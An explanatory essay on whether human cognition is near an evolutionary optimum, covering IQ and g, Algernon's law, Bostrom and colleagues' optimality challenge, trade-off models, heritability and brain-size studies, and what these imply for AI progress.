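# Is human cognition near an optimum, and what do differences in intelligence imply for AI progress?

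## The question and the terms it uses

Healthy human brains have the same parts in the same places, grow from nearly the same genes and use between 10 and 20 watts. Yet people differ a great deal in what they can work out. A few prove new mathematical theorems, while many well-educated people cannot follow the proofs even when someone explains them slowly. Psychologists have studied such differences for more than a century. More recently, people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken an interest, because the brain is the best-known example of a general-purpose thinking machine and might hold a clue about how hard such machines are to improve.

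Writers on AI have reached opposite forecasts about AI progress from two different starting points. One is that human thinking is already close to an optimum, so most changes to a brain would make it worse. The other is that a slight difference between two brains can separate a mathematician from a person who struggles with fractions, which suggests that minds in general are easy to improve.

### Two opposed inferences

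The argument from variation holds that small differences between minds can produce large differences in ability. Everyone has roughly the same brain and grows up with roughly comparable experience, but the strongest thinkers can do things that the weakest cannot do at all. Their minds must therefore differ only slightly, compared with how much a mind could be changed. Engineers can change an AI system's structure, learning rule and training material at will, so large gains should be within easy reach. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) disputes a version of the argument that also makes a claim about speed. In that version, the range of human intelligence is a thin slice of the space of possible minds, and AI will cross it so fast that it becomes superhuman before anyone notices it was nearly human. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017)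 attributes a similar argument to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The argument from optimality holds that natural selection has worked on brains for so long that it has probably already made the easy improvements. Physical limits also make further improvement hard, because a bigger brain needs longer nerve fibres, which delay signals, and the thicker fibres that would make up the delay take up room. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites a model in which the human brain falls 20–30% short of the best processing ability possible for a brain of its type, and concludes that the existing body plan offers no step-by-step route to anything better. Other writers extend the argument to AI. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, reasons that if the brain is efficient in both its hardware and its software, an AI that rewrites its own code has little or no room to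 make itself vastly more efficient. Cannell still expected AI to reach the human level, but thought that anything far above it would take far more computation. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay from the opposing side, names Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel as sceptics about AI risk who argue from the constraints on evolved brains.

Both arguments date from a time when machines still fell well short of people at most hard thinking. Since then AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported. No human yet fully understands the proof, according to the Fields medallist James Maynard in International Business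 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI's performance is less even outside mathematics. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rates the newest Claude model as "almost" a match for most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some areas. The dispute is therefore now about how much further machines can go, how quickly, and at what cost, rather than whether they can match people at hard intellectual work.

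### IQ, g and the standard deviation

Nearly all the evidence on human differences comes from mental tests, so it helps to know how a score comes about. A test is a set of questions, or items, of graded difficulty. *Binet’s Error* (2017) explains how test makers establish the difficulty of an item: they count the share of people who get it right. The makers then give the whole test to a large sample, put the raw scores in order, and convert each person's place in that order into a position on a bell curve. By convention the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population, of 15 points. In symbols,

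IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of SDs above or below the mean at which a bell curve would put somebody of that rank. A person who outscores 84% of the sample has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Outscoring about 98% gives a z of 2 and an IQ of 130. Roughly two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.

General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind the correlations between people's results on different mental tests. It is distinct from an IQ score, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll re-examined more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had denied that a general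 factor existed. He found positive correlations between test results in every study, and in each one a single general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more.

To estimate it, a researcher gives many people a varied set of tests, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between people. The rest of the variation can come from a person being good at memory tasks in particular, being good at one specific test, or having a good day.

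*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (2026) gives an example of estimating g, using four tests taken by 76,783 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The tests covered memory for numbers, reaction time, matching pairs of cards, and joining up numbers and letters in alternating order. One factor explained 38.9% of the variance, and when the researchers changed some of the tests, the new estimates of g correlated with the old one at 0.8 or better. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the best weighted sum would capture 25% of the variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total. So the common factor in a short battery like this is real but fairly modest.

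It is also fairly durable. Deary and colleagues report that scores at age 11 correlate with scores at about age 80 at between 0.6 and 0.7. Nobody knows why scores on different tests correlate with one another. One possibility is that a single property of the brain, perhaps its speed, affects performance on all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) reviews another explanation, the sampling model, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. Which explanation is right matters for the argument from variation. If g is one property, one small change might improve all of a person's cognitive abilities. If the sampling model is right, a person with high g may have many components that each work somewhat better than usual, and there is no single property for an engineer to adjust.

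### Ranks and amounts

An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to others of the same age, with scores spaced to fit a bell curve. Saying that one person is twice as intelligent as another would require a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units, as the scales for length and weight do. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that no such scale exists for intelligence. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population and a person with an IQ of 100 is in the middle, but this does not make the first person 30% smarter.

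Even the gaps between scores are hard to interpret. Haier classes IQ as an interval scale, on which equal gaps should represent equal differences in intelligence, but warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) argues that the scores are ordinal at best, so they can do no more than rank people. Haier's example seems to support this stricter view.

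This makes it hard to call the differences between people large or small without specifying a scale. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* measures output, and by that measure some people outdo others many times over at the same cognitive task. This suggests that the range from mediocre to genius is much wider than the range below mediocre, though the page adds that learning or non-cognitive skills may explain part of the gap. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) considers a more absolute scale, running from zero to whatever is physically possible. The whole human range could be a tiny part of that scale, so the same differences could be large by one measure and small by the other. Response time in milliseconds is a real ratio measure, and Haier discusses a proposal by Arthur Jensen to build on it, but reacting quickly is very different from complex reasoning such as proving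 theorems.

### Local and global optima

An optimum is always relative to a stated measure, such as height. Suppose seven spots in a row have heights of 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6, and a walker starts at the first, moves one spot at a time, and only goes up. The walker stops at the second spot because the ground drops on both sides. That spot is a local optimum: every small change makes things worse, though a larger change might improve them. The sixth spot, with a height of 9, is the global optimum, the best state possible. To reach it, the walker would have to jump four spots at once or go down first, and the rules forbid both.

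Natural selection is a bit like the walker, in that it mostly works through small changes and tends to remove the harmful ones. But height on its landscape stands for fitness, meaning expected reproductive success, rather than intelligence. A change that raises intelligence can lower fitness when there is a trade-off, meaning that more of one valued thing leaves less of another. A larger brain, for example, needs more food and makes birth harder. A species could therefore be at a peak of the fitness landscape but only halfway up a slope on a landscape where height stands for skill at mathematics.

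"Near an optimum" is also ambiguous. It can mean that little improvement in performance is possible, or that few changes are needed to reach the optimum. In the model that Hofman cites, the human brain is fairly near the optimum in the first sense but far from it in the second. The best brain of the human type outperforms the present one by a fairly modest margin, but it has about twice the volume, and reaching it would require improving wiring, signalling and heat removal together.

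### Design, instance and learning

People who say that "the brain" is or is not at its best may be referring to its design, to an instance of that design, or to what an individual has learned. The design is the plan that members of a species share. An instance is one individual who grew from that plan, with their own copying errors, illnesses and accidents of development. What an individual has learned includes things like a language, long division and the habit of checking an answer.

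Grace uses a yard full of rocket cars to illustrate the difference between a design and an instance of it. The cars all look the same, but some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, an afternoon of tinkering will fix it, because the car already contains nearly all the work of designing a fast one. An amateur whose home-made car is about to reach two miles an hour has something more like two centuries of work left. The fast cars in the yard are better instances of the design that the slow ones share. Learning would correspond to the skill of the drivers, who can record very different times in identical cars.

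Any of these could be at an optimum without the others. The human design might be a local optimum even if every living person falls short of it because everyone carries a few harmful mutations. Two people with equally good brains might differ greatly in what they can prove because one of them spent ten years on number theory.

Differences between people reflect a mix of instance and learning. They are weak evidence of how hard the design would be to improve, because people share the design. The best thinkers show what it can yield when things go well, but a better design, if one exists, might yield more.

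Drugs change the state of one instance for some hours without changing the design. If a stimulant reliably raised healthy people's scores on a test, that would show that their usual state was below its best for that test. But a higher score may not mean greater ability. Haier gives the example of a student who takes a college entrance exam while ill and scores higher later, when well. The second score is probably just a better estimate of the student's existing ability, and a drug that relieves tiredness could produce the same pattern. *Messing with the mind* (Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that cognitive-enhancing drugs will not produce "augmented" brains, because scientists understand too little about how evolution shaped the networks behind human thinking. That is a good reason to expect such drugs to be hard to invent, but it is weaker evidence that the brain has no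 room to improve, because a poorly understood brain would be hard to improve whether or not it was near its best.

Brain injury also changes an instance, sometimes permanently and usually for the worse. When a new skill appears after an injury, the person may have had the ability unused for years or may have learned it through practice since the injury. None of these cases alters the human design. Evidence about the effects of changing the design has to come from comparisons between species, from engineering models like the one Hofman cites, or from machines, which have designs of their own.

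## What it means for cognition to be at an optimum

Anyone who claims that human thinking is near an optimum has to specify how they measure thinking and which alternatives they compare it with. The human brain might be the best that a few mutations could produce and still be far from the best that an engineer could design. Most people who make the claim assume that natural selection has already made the easy improvements.

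### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Algernon's Law*, an essay about how surgeons might one day raise intelligence: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes the mouse and then a man brilliant for a while, before both decline.

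If a simple change to the brain could make people much more intelligent without doing harm, a mutation with the same effect would probably have appeared long ago. Its carriers would have had more surviving children than other people, and the mutation would have spread until everybody had it. So if a simple change still seems likely to produce a large gain, it probably has a drawback that outweighed the gain in the past.

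The law covers only simple changes, because a complicated one may never have arisen by mutation, and only major ones, because a small improvement could still be spreading. The disadvantage is also evolutionary, measured only in descendants. A person can accept the law and still want the enhancement, as Yudkowsky did. The essay points out that people may be happy to live with the drawback, that a designer could combine several changes that would each be harmful alone, and that what benefits a person's genes need not benefit the person. Yudkowsky compared the law to Murphy's law, as something an engineer should know by heart and can sometimes get around.

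The essay proposed stimulating part of a child's brain so that one ability would take neurons from others. Yudkowsky had no experimental evidence that this would work. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, an early mailing-list post, also describes the brain as already working at capacity, and compares hoping for a huge free gain to trying to speed up a computer by doubling the wattage. Anyone who wants a real gain has to add resources and explain why evolution did not add them.

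Yudkowsky (2002) later argued, in *Re: improvement via evolution*, that complex evolved systems can be improved in many ways, because a mutation in one gene can adjust a whole coordinated system. This is in tension with Algernon's law, and the writer Damien Broderick asked what had happened to it. The version of the law in that thread is softer, with an enhancement only "probably" a disadvantage. But if single mutations can easily improve a brain, selection is also more likely to have made those improvements already.

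The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took up the law in 2010 as "the Algernon argument" and applied it to nootropics, drugs and supplements that people take hoping to think better. Many of these act on receptors that the brain can stimulate with its own chemicals. If more stimulation helped, the brain would probably already provide it. Gwern therefore expects little from a new pill unless somebody can explain why evolution missed the benefit. In *Notes on nootropics I tried, and my experiments*, Gwern adds that any of many features of the brain could be the bottleneck, and that a drug that helps at one dose is often harmful at a higher one.

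Gwern's version is mainly about the burden of proof, and it is a fair criticism of people who expect a pill to work just because they can't see why it wouldn't. But both versions assume that any change that is easy for a surgeon or a chemist would also have been easy for a mutation, which is often false. Penicillin would have saved many of our ancestors, yet no human body has ever made it. Mutations alter proteins and when and where cells make them, which is only a small share of what a chemist can do. The argument is therefore strong against a drug that merely raises the level of something the brain already makes, but weak against an electronic implant.

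### Why evolution might have missed an improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the same suspicion into a procedure for judging proposed enhancements of the human body and mind. They ask of each proposal, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. A proposal deserves a closer look if there is a good answer, but if nobody can think of one, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback.

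Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revise the scheme in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They liken evolution to a superb engineer and look for places where the comparison fails, because a much worse engineer could still do better there. They identify three reasons it can fail: altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

Altered trade-offs arise when the environment changes faster than the genes. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. The physicist David Wolpert calls this an "off-the-charts fitness cost" in Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks, what's the benefit of a brain?* (2026). But the absolute amount of energy is small. A brain that runs on 15 to 20 watts uses roughly 310 to 410 kilocalories a day, so one that used a tenth more would need another 30 to 40, or about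 a third of a banana. That could matter to a forager's child in a bad season, but it matters very little to someone with easy access to food.

The birth canal is a similar case. A baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that must also suit walking upright, and before modern surgery a head that was too large could kill both mother and child. Caesarean section has relaxed that limit. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that slightly more brain growth before birth, or a slightly longer period of growth after it, might have been harmful in the past but could be beneficial now.

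It is unclear how much a larger brain would improve anyone's cognition. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so brain size is associated with only about 16% of the variation in ability between people. It is also unclear how much of a disadvantage the brain's energy use was in the past. According to Wolpert, researchers had never rigorously examined the trade-off between that energy use and the advantages of intelligence. Fifteen researchers met in February 2026 to begin examining it, and the Santa Fe Institute reports that they found intelligence itself very hard to define.

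The demands on the brain have changed too. A hunter-gatherer needed to notice movement at the edge of vision, whereas an office worker needs to ignore it and keep reading. A change that made people concentrate more on one task and watch their surroundings less might have been fatal in the past but useful at work today. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that keep people awake. Sleep has functions besides saving energy that nobody fully understands, so cheap food is not enough reason to think that people can safely sleep less.

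Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that would have raised fitness even in the old environment but that selection could not reach, or has not reached yet. For example, evolution could hardly have produced silicon chips in the skull. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, where an improvement needs several changes at once and each is harmful by itself. A related problem is that selection acts on all of a gene's effects together. The gene variant APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also lowers the rate of childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. An engineer could in principle keep the gene active in childhood and silence it later.

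Sometimes selection is simply slow. Bostrom and colleagues consider a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% and starts at a frequency of 0.01%. It needs about 9,200 generations to reach 50%, which is some 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. (They describe the mutation as recessive, but their figure fits one that already helps people with a single copy. A mutation that helped only people with two copies would take around 10 million generations, because at the start almost nobody has two.)

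This is a good objection to the idea that evolution has finished improving the brain, but a weaker objection to Algernon's law. The time a mutation needs to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its advantage, so one that raised fitness by 5% would spread as far in about 185 generations, or less than 5,000 years. If a major gain in intelligence had brought a major gain in fitness, it should have spread long ago. Slow selection leaves many slight improvements that have not yet reached everyone. Together they might add up to a lot, but no single mutation, and perhaps no single drug, would supply them all.

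*What is Algernon's Law?* and *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement* both offer iodine as a counterexample. Evolution had no way to add iodine to salt, but doing so improves health on a huge scale, so technology can help where genes cannot. But iodine works by preventing a deficiency that damages the developing brain, which is like mending a fuel tank in Grace's yard of rocket cars. It brings people up to the normal human range but not beyond it.

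The remaining kind of answer is value discordance, where people want things that natural selection never favoured, or favoured less than they would like. For example, geneticists have bred "Doogie" mice with better long-term memories than ordinary mice, and the animals also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. The extra pain would probably have lowered a wild mouse's fitness, but a person might decide that a better memory is worth it. When nobody can identify an enhancement's drawback, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because it could be as bad as a serious illness that appears years later.

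Mathematics may be the most important case. Hardly anyone's ancestors had more children because they could do algebra, so selection cannot have tuned the brain for algebra in particular. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability in formal mathematics, perhaps in exchange for a worse sense of smell or direction. This is plausible, but mathematicians also rely on memory, attention and a general capacity to learn, all of which selection did act on. The room for improvement may lie only in whatever else mathematics requires.

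The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have objected that the challenge assumes too much about how well evolution optimises. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make the procedure too cautious. It would raise more false alarms, and any proposal that still passed would deserve extra confidence. This is a fair defence of a safety check, but it helps much less in judging how near the brain is to its best, where a false alarm is as bad as any other mistake. It is also much easier to invent a reason why some trait would have been a disadvantage on the savannah than to measure the disadvantage.

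### A peak in fitness on a slope in intelligence

Value discordance might suggest that evolution and human wishes have to pull in very different directions before people can gain much. A small example shows that they do not. Let x be some trait of the brain, measured in standard deviations from the value that gives the highest fitness, and let

fitness = 1 − 0.01x².

Suppose also that each unit of x adds 10 IQ points. Someone at x = 0 is at the fitness peak and has an IQ of 100. Moving from there to x = 0.5 adds 5 points and lowers fitness by 0.25%. If people at the peak raise an average of 2 children, people at x = 0.5 raise an average of 1.995, a difference that almost no study could detect. Moving from the peak to x = 1 adds 10 points and lowers fitness by 1%, and moving to x = 2 adds 20 points and lowers fitness by 4%.

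The first few points of intelligence gained beyond the optimum reduce fitness very little because a smooth peak is flat at the top. The slope of fitness is −0.02x, which is zero at x = 0, while intelligence keeps rising at 10 points per unit. Fitness and intelligence could peak in the same place only if intelligence also stopped rising there, and there is no general reason why it should.

The figure of 10 points is invented, and a real trait might add far less, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Even if Algernon's law held for every possible change to this trait, so that every gain in intelligence lowered fitness, 10 points would still be available for a loss of fitness that most parents would never notice. Selection would also be slow to remove the people who had those points, because it is weak where the fitness peak is flat. A brain near its fitness optimum could therefore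 still have plenty of room for more intelligence. How much depends on the two slopes, which we can't determine from evolutionary reasoning alone.

### Trade-offs within a task and between tasks

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig took up the question in 2011, focusing more on thinking itself. They argued that more of a mental ability is not always better, because too much of it can harm the task it is meant to help, or help that task but harm another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?* summarises their argument for general readers.

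Their model of the first problem concerns how long to stick with a goal. Imagine someone searching for information, who gets most of what a page has to offer in the first few seconds and less and less after that. Moving to a new page takes time. Let the payoff from t seconds on one goal be

F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t),

and let each switch cost T = 5 seconds. The person wants the highest payoff per second overall, so the quantity to maximise is F(t)/(t + T).

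| Time on each goal | Payoff from each goal | Payoff per second, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 seconds | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 6 seconds | 0.97 | 0.088 |
| 10 seconds | 1.00 | 0.067 |

The best time to leave a goal is when one more moment on it would bring in no more than the average moment does. In symbols, this is when F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T), which gives about 2.9 seconds with these numbers. A person who stays for 6 seconds collects more from each goal but about 15% less per second. Performance therefore rises with the time spent on each goal up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted-U curve.

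The curve predicts that a drug that makes people persist longer will help some and harm others. Suppose it adds 2 seconds to everyone's time on a goal. A distractible person who used to leave after 1 second now leaves after 3 and gains 39%. Someone who already left at the best time now stays for 4.9 seconds and loses about 8%. Hills and Hertwig thought that stimulants fit this pattern, mainly helping people who start from a lower level. Hills gives the everyday example of driving, which requires concentrating on things that keep changing, so fixating on a billboard is dangerous.

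The optimum also depends on the environment. If switching goals took 10 seconds instead of 5, the best time to spend on each goal would rise from 2.9 to 3.7 seconds. A person could therefore be too persistent in one job and too distractible in another without any change in their brain.

The model explains how a person can be too persistent but not how anyone could be too fast, which limits what it implies about intelligence. Raising the 0.6 in the formula to 0.9, so that the person extracts information 50% faster, increases the best achievable rate from 0.104 to about 0.120, and nothing in the model offsets this gain. Any drawback to faster or more accurate thinking would have to come from outside the task.

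Hills and Hertwig's other trade-off has such a drawback, because improving one ability weakens another. Suppose two abilities, A and B, share 100 units of a brain resource, and performance on each is the square root of its share, so that returns diminish. An even split gives each ability a score of 7.07, and no other split gives a higher total. Now move 20 units from B to A. A rises to 8.37, a gain of 1.30, but B falls to 5.48, a loss of 1.59. Hills and Hertwig call this a gain/loss asymmetry, meaning that at the best balance, improving one ability lowers the other by more. Away from that balance, the gain can exceed the loss. If A began with only 20 units, the same transfer would raise it by 1.85 and lower B by only 1.20.

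The even split is best only if A and B matter equally. If A counted double, because modern work rewards it more, the best split would be 80 to 20. This is a numerical example of the altered trade-off described by Bostrom and colleagues. Somebody could therefore do better in today's world by making a change that would be a loss under the old weights in Hills and Hertwig's model.

The most vivid cases involve memory. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii found faces hard to remember because he noticed every shift of expression, so each face seemed to keep changing. People with post-traumatic stress disorder cannot stop remembering something terrible, and Hills calls memory "a double-edged sword" for that reason. These extreme cases do not show that a slightly better memory would harm an ordinary person.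 In a milder case, people who can hold a lot in mind at once are often worse at noticing their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, but that looks more like a side effect of good concentration than a serious handicap.

Hills concludes that drugs may improve particular abilities but are unlikely to produce an all-round "supermind". The general factor, g, poses an obvious difficulty for this view. If one ability could improve only by weakening another, people who did well on one mental test should tend to do badly on others, but they tend to do well. Both findings can be true, because each brain may face trade-offs while some brains have more resources or waste less of them. Similarly, every household has to choose between spending on its house and spending on its car, yet people with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some households are richer. But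 then the trade-offs explain only how a brain divides its resources. They do not show that the total is near its maximum, and the total matters most for general intelligence.

### Testing for an optimum by making small changes

At a local optimum for a given ability, every small change to the brain lowers that ability. If even one small change reliably raises it, the brain was not at a local optimum for that ability. Researchers can test this by making a small change and measuring the result, without knowing how the brain evolved or what the best possible brain looks like.

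Changing a factor that affects cognition in both directions helps show whether it is at an optimum. If performance falls either way, that suggests the factor is at a peak, while a gain one way and a loss the other shows that it isn't at one. Suppose a person's score on a memory test is 100 − 4d², where d is the distance of some brain chemical from its best level. Someone at the best level scores 100 and drops to 99 if a drug moves the chemical half a unit either way. Someone one unit too low scores 96, rises to 99 with half a unit more, and falls to 91 with half a unit less.

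Group averages can hide this. If half the people in a group are one unit too low and half are one unit too high, everyone scores 96. Raising the chemical by half a unit moves the first half up to 99 and the others down to 91, for an average of 95. Lowering it by half a unit also gives an average of 95. The group appears to be at an optimum, although nobody in it is, and everyone could gain 4 points from the right dose. A drug trial therefore needs to report how people at different starting levels respond.

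If a drug passes the test and repeatedly raises people's scores on some task, their usual state was below its best for that task in those conditions. This would not show that their thinking as a whole could improve, because they might do worse on another task that nobody measured. In the example with 100 shared units, A improves when it takes units from B, even though the brain's total is already the best possible. To rule out such a trade-off, researchers would have to test a wide range of abilities for long enough to catch harms that appear later, such as lost sleep.

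If a drug raised people's cognitive test scores by 3 points, that would not show that the human design is below its optimum, because the drug might only have relieved tiredness. Even if the drug did improve on the design, the size of the gain would be weak evidence of how much more improvement is possible. Those 3 points could be a small part of the available gain or nearly all of it.

An injury is harder to interpret because destroying brain tissue is seldom a small change, and a large change can improve an ability even if the brain was at a local optimum. If someone really did draw or calculate better straight after an injury, with no extra practice, the lost tissue had most likely been competing with that skill or suppressing it. That would be evidence of a trade-off, and the person's other abilities would show what had been lost in exchange.

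Failed attempts to improve cognition are weaker evidence than successful ones. Hitting a computer usually makes it run worse, whether it is the best computer or a bad one, and a drug that floods the whole brain may be closer to a blow than to a small adjustment. A failure is therefore informative only if the change was very small. If cognition is on a smooth slope rather than at a peak, about half of all tiny random changes will improve it, however many features the brain has, whereas large random changes to a complicated system nearly always make it worse. If many small, varied changes all made people think slightly worse, that would be good evidence of a local optimum. But small changes have small effects, especially near a flat peak, so it would take very large trials to tell a slight loss from no change.

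## Where differences in intelligence between people come from

Reproduction varies human brains in thousands of small, random ways, much like an experiment that nobody could run deliberately. Each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA, plus a few dozen new mutations, and has a unique childhood. If researchers can work out which of these differences affect test scores, and why natural selection has left them in place, they can learn something about whether the human design itself falls short of an optimum or only individual brains do.

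### Heritability from twins and from DNA

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for. The usual way to estimate it is to compare twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, and both kinds grow up in the same home at the same time. Suppose the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.50. The extra half of shared DNA has raised the correlation by 0.30, so DNA as a whole should account for twice that:

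heritability = 2 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60.

In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries. They estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41% at age nine, 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen. Heritability may rise with age because older children choose more of their surroundings, and their genes influence those choices. For example, a child who likes reading ends up with more books.

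Twin studies assume that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. DNA sequencing allows a check without this assumption, because it can be used to estimate heritability from people who are not close relatives. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others, and researchers estimate heritability from how much more similar those pairs' scores are. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, did this with 347,630 people in UK Biobank and about 40 million DNA variants. For fluid intelligence, which the Biobank measures with a short reasoning test, they estimated a heritability of 33%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The estimate from close relatives in the same database was 41%, and the difference could be due to chance.

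Both are below the twin estimate for seventeen-year-olds, but the test lasts only two minutes, so luck affects the scores a lot. If a third of the variation in scores were noise, a heritability of 33% for the score would mean about 50% for the ability behind it. Geography can instead inflate estimates. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their figures for fluid intelligence and education were too high until they corrected for where people were born, because people with similar DNA tend to come from the same places, and those places also differ in other ways.

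Even with a heritability of 33%, the genetic spread in IQ is sizeable, with a standard deviation of about 8.6 points (the square root of 0.33, or 0.57, times the total SD of 15). This figure describes how people in one country differ now, so we can't use it to infer how high anyone's score could go in a different environment or with a new combination of genetic variants.

### Common variants and rare ones

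No single gene accounts for much of this spread. The physicist Stephen Hsu pointed out in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus, 2014) that the largest effect then known for a common variant was less than one IQ point. A variant worth 15 points would have been far easier to find, so there must be thousands of small ones. Later searches have confirmed this. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence in a study of almost 270,000 people, but a score that added up the effects predicted only about 5% of the differences between people in new samples.

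Natural selection keeps seriously harmful variants rare, so the more of the spread in intelligence comes from rare variants, the more it looks like accumulated damage. In 2018, David Hill and colleagues estimated the contribution of rare variants using about 20,000 members of Scottish families. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, so comparing them captures the effects of rare variants that standard genotyping chips miss. The variants missed by the chips accounted for more than half of the genetic differences in intelligence, and including them brought the estimate of the total genetic contribution close to those from twin studies.

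Wainschtein and colleagues used sequencing to measure many of the rare variants directly. Variants with a population frequency below 1% accounted for about 22% of the heritability that sequencing detected, averaged over 34 traits. The share from rare variants was largest for years of education, at about 43%. Rare variants therefore contribute substantially to traits related to cognition, though common variants contribute more in these data.

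Some rare genetic variants are clearly faults. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues studied the protein-coding DNA of 485,930 adults and identified eight genes in which rare variants had large effects on cognitive function. These genes partly overlapped with those behind developmental disorders, although the adults came from the general population. People with such a variant are like the rocket car with the broken fuel tank in Grace's yard. Very few people carry any one of these variants, so they explain little of the difference between an average person and a brilliant one.

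Most gene studies compare people from different families, which makes genetic variants look more powerful than they are. A mother with variants linked to more schooling may pass them to her child and also fill the house with books, and a study of unrelated people attributes the effects of both to the variants. People also tend to marry others with a similar education, so a person with one helpful variant is more likely to have others, which inflates the estimated effect of each.

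Comparing siblings removes most of this, because they share parents and a home, and chance decides which of them gets which variant. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues used data on 178,086 siblings to compare estimates for the population with estimates within families. They could trace about 24% of the differences in cognitive ability to common variants in the population, but only about 14% within families. The drop was much steeper for education. The variants do affect the person who carries them, but a good part of their apparent effect in ordinary studies comes from the families and places that go with them.

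### Brain size

Volume is the most obvious physical difference between healthy brains. Slate Star Codex cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the largest was over 40% bigger than the smallest. If a bigger brain simply made a person more intelligent, differences this large should produce noticeable differences in intelligence.

Brain volume correlates modestly with intelligence. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 148 samples with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, well below the 0.4 that Bostrom and colleagues used. They also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished. UK Biobank has since provided much larger samples. Using its data, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test in 13,608 people. Simon Cox and colleagues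 found a correlation of 0.28 using a general factor from four tests, which is a less noisy measure. At correlations of 0.24 to 0.28, brain volume statistically accounts for about 6–8% of the variation in intelligence.

Comparing siblings again gives a lower figure. James Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that the sibling with the bigger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 in 1,022 people. A brain one SD larger than a sibling's (roughly a tenth bigger) would then go with less than 3 extra IQ points, which is a small gain given how much energy the brain uses. But a good design may be able to gain more from extra tissue, because nothing else about these brains changed to make use of it. Slate Star Codex also suggests that most mutations that harm the brain make it less efficient for its size rather than smaller. If so, people's brains differ in quality by more than you would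 guess from their volumes.

### Schooling and the Flynn effect

Schooling raises intelligence test scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people, keeping only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay at school longer. The estimated gain for each extra year of education was about 1 IQ point in studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, about 2 in studies of legal changes that kept a whole generation at school longer, and about 5 in studies that compared children of almost the same age on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. The last estimate comes from young children, and the gain might partly fade.

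Several extra years of school could therefore raise someone's score by as much as one genetic SD, or 8.6 points. It's less clear which abilities improve. In 2015 Ritchie and two colleagues followed about 1,100 Scots who had taken the same test at 11 and at about 70. Their results fitted best with education improving some specific skills directly, rather than raising g and so improving every skill. School seems to affect what people have learned more than how well their brains learn.

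The average scores of whole populations rose through most of the twentieth century, by much more than any pupil's score in these studies. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the philosopher James Flynn. Pietschnig and Martin Voracek put the rise at about 3 IQ points a decade, based on tests of nearly four million people in 31 countries, with larger gains in abstract reasoning than in knowledge. Nautilus gives a total rise of two SDs, or 30 points, in some cases, which is too large for genetic change to explain over about four generations.

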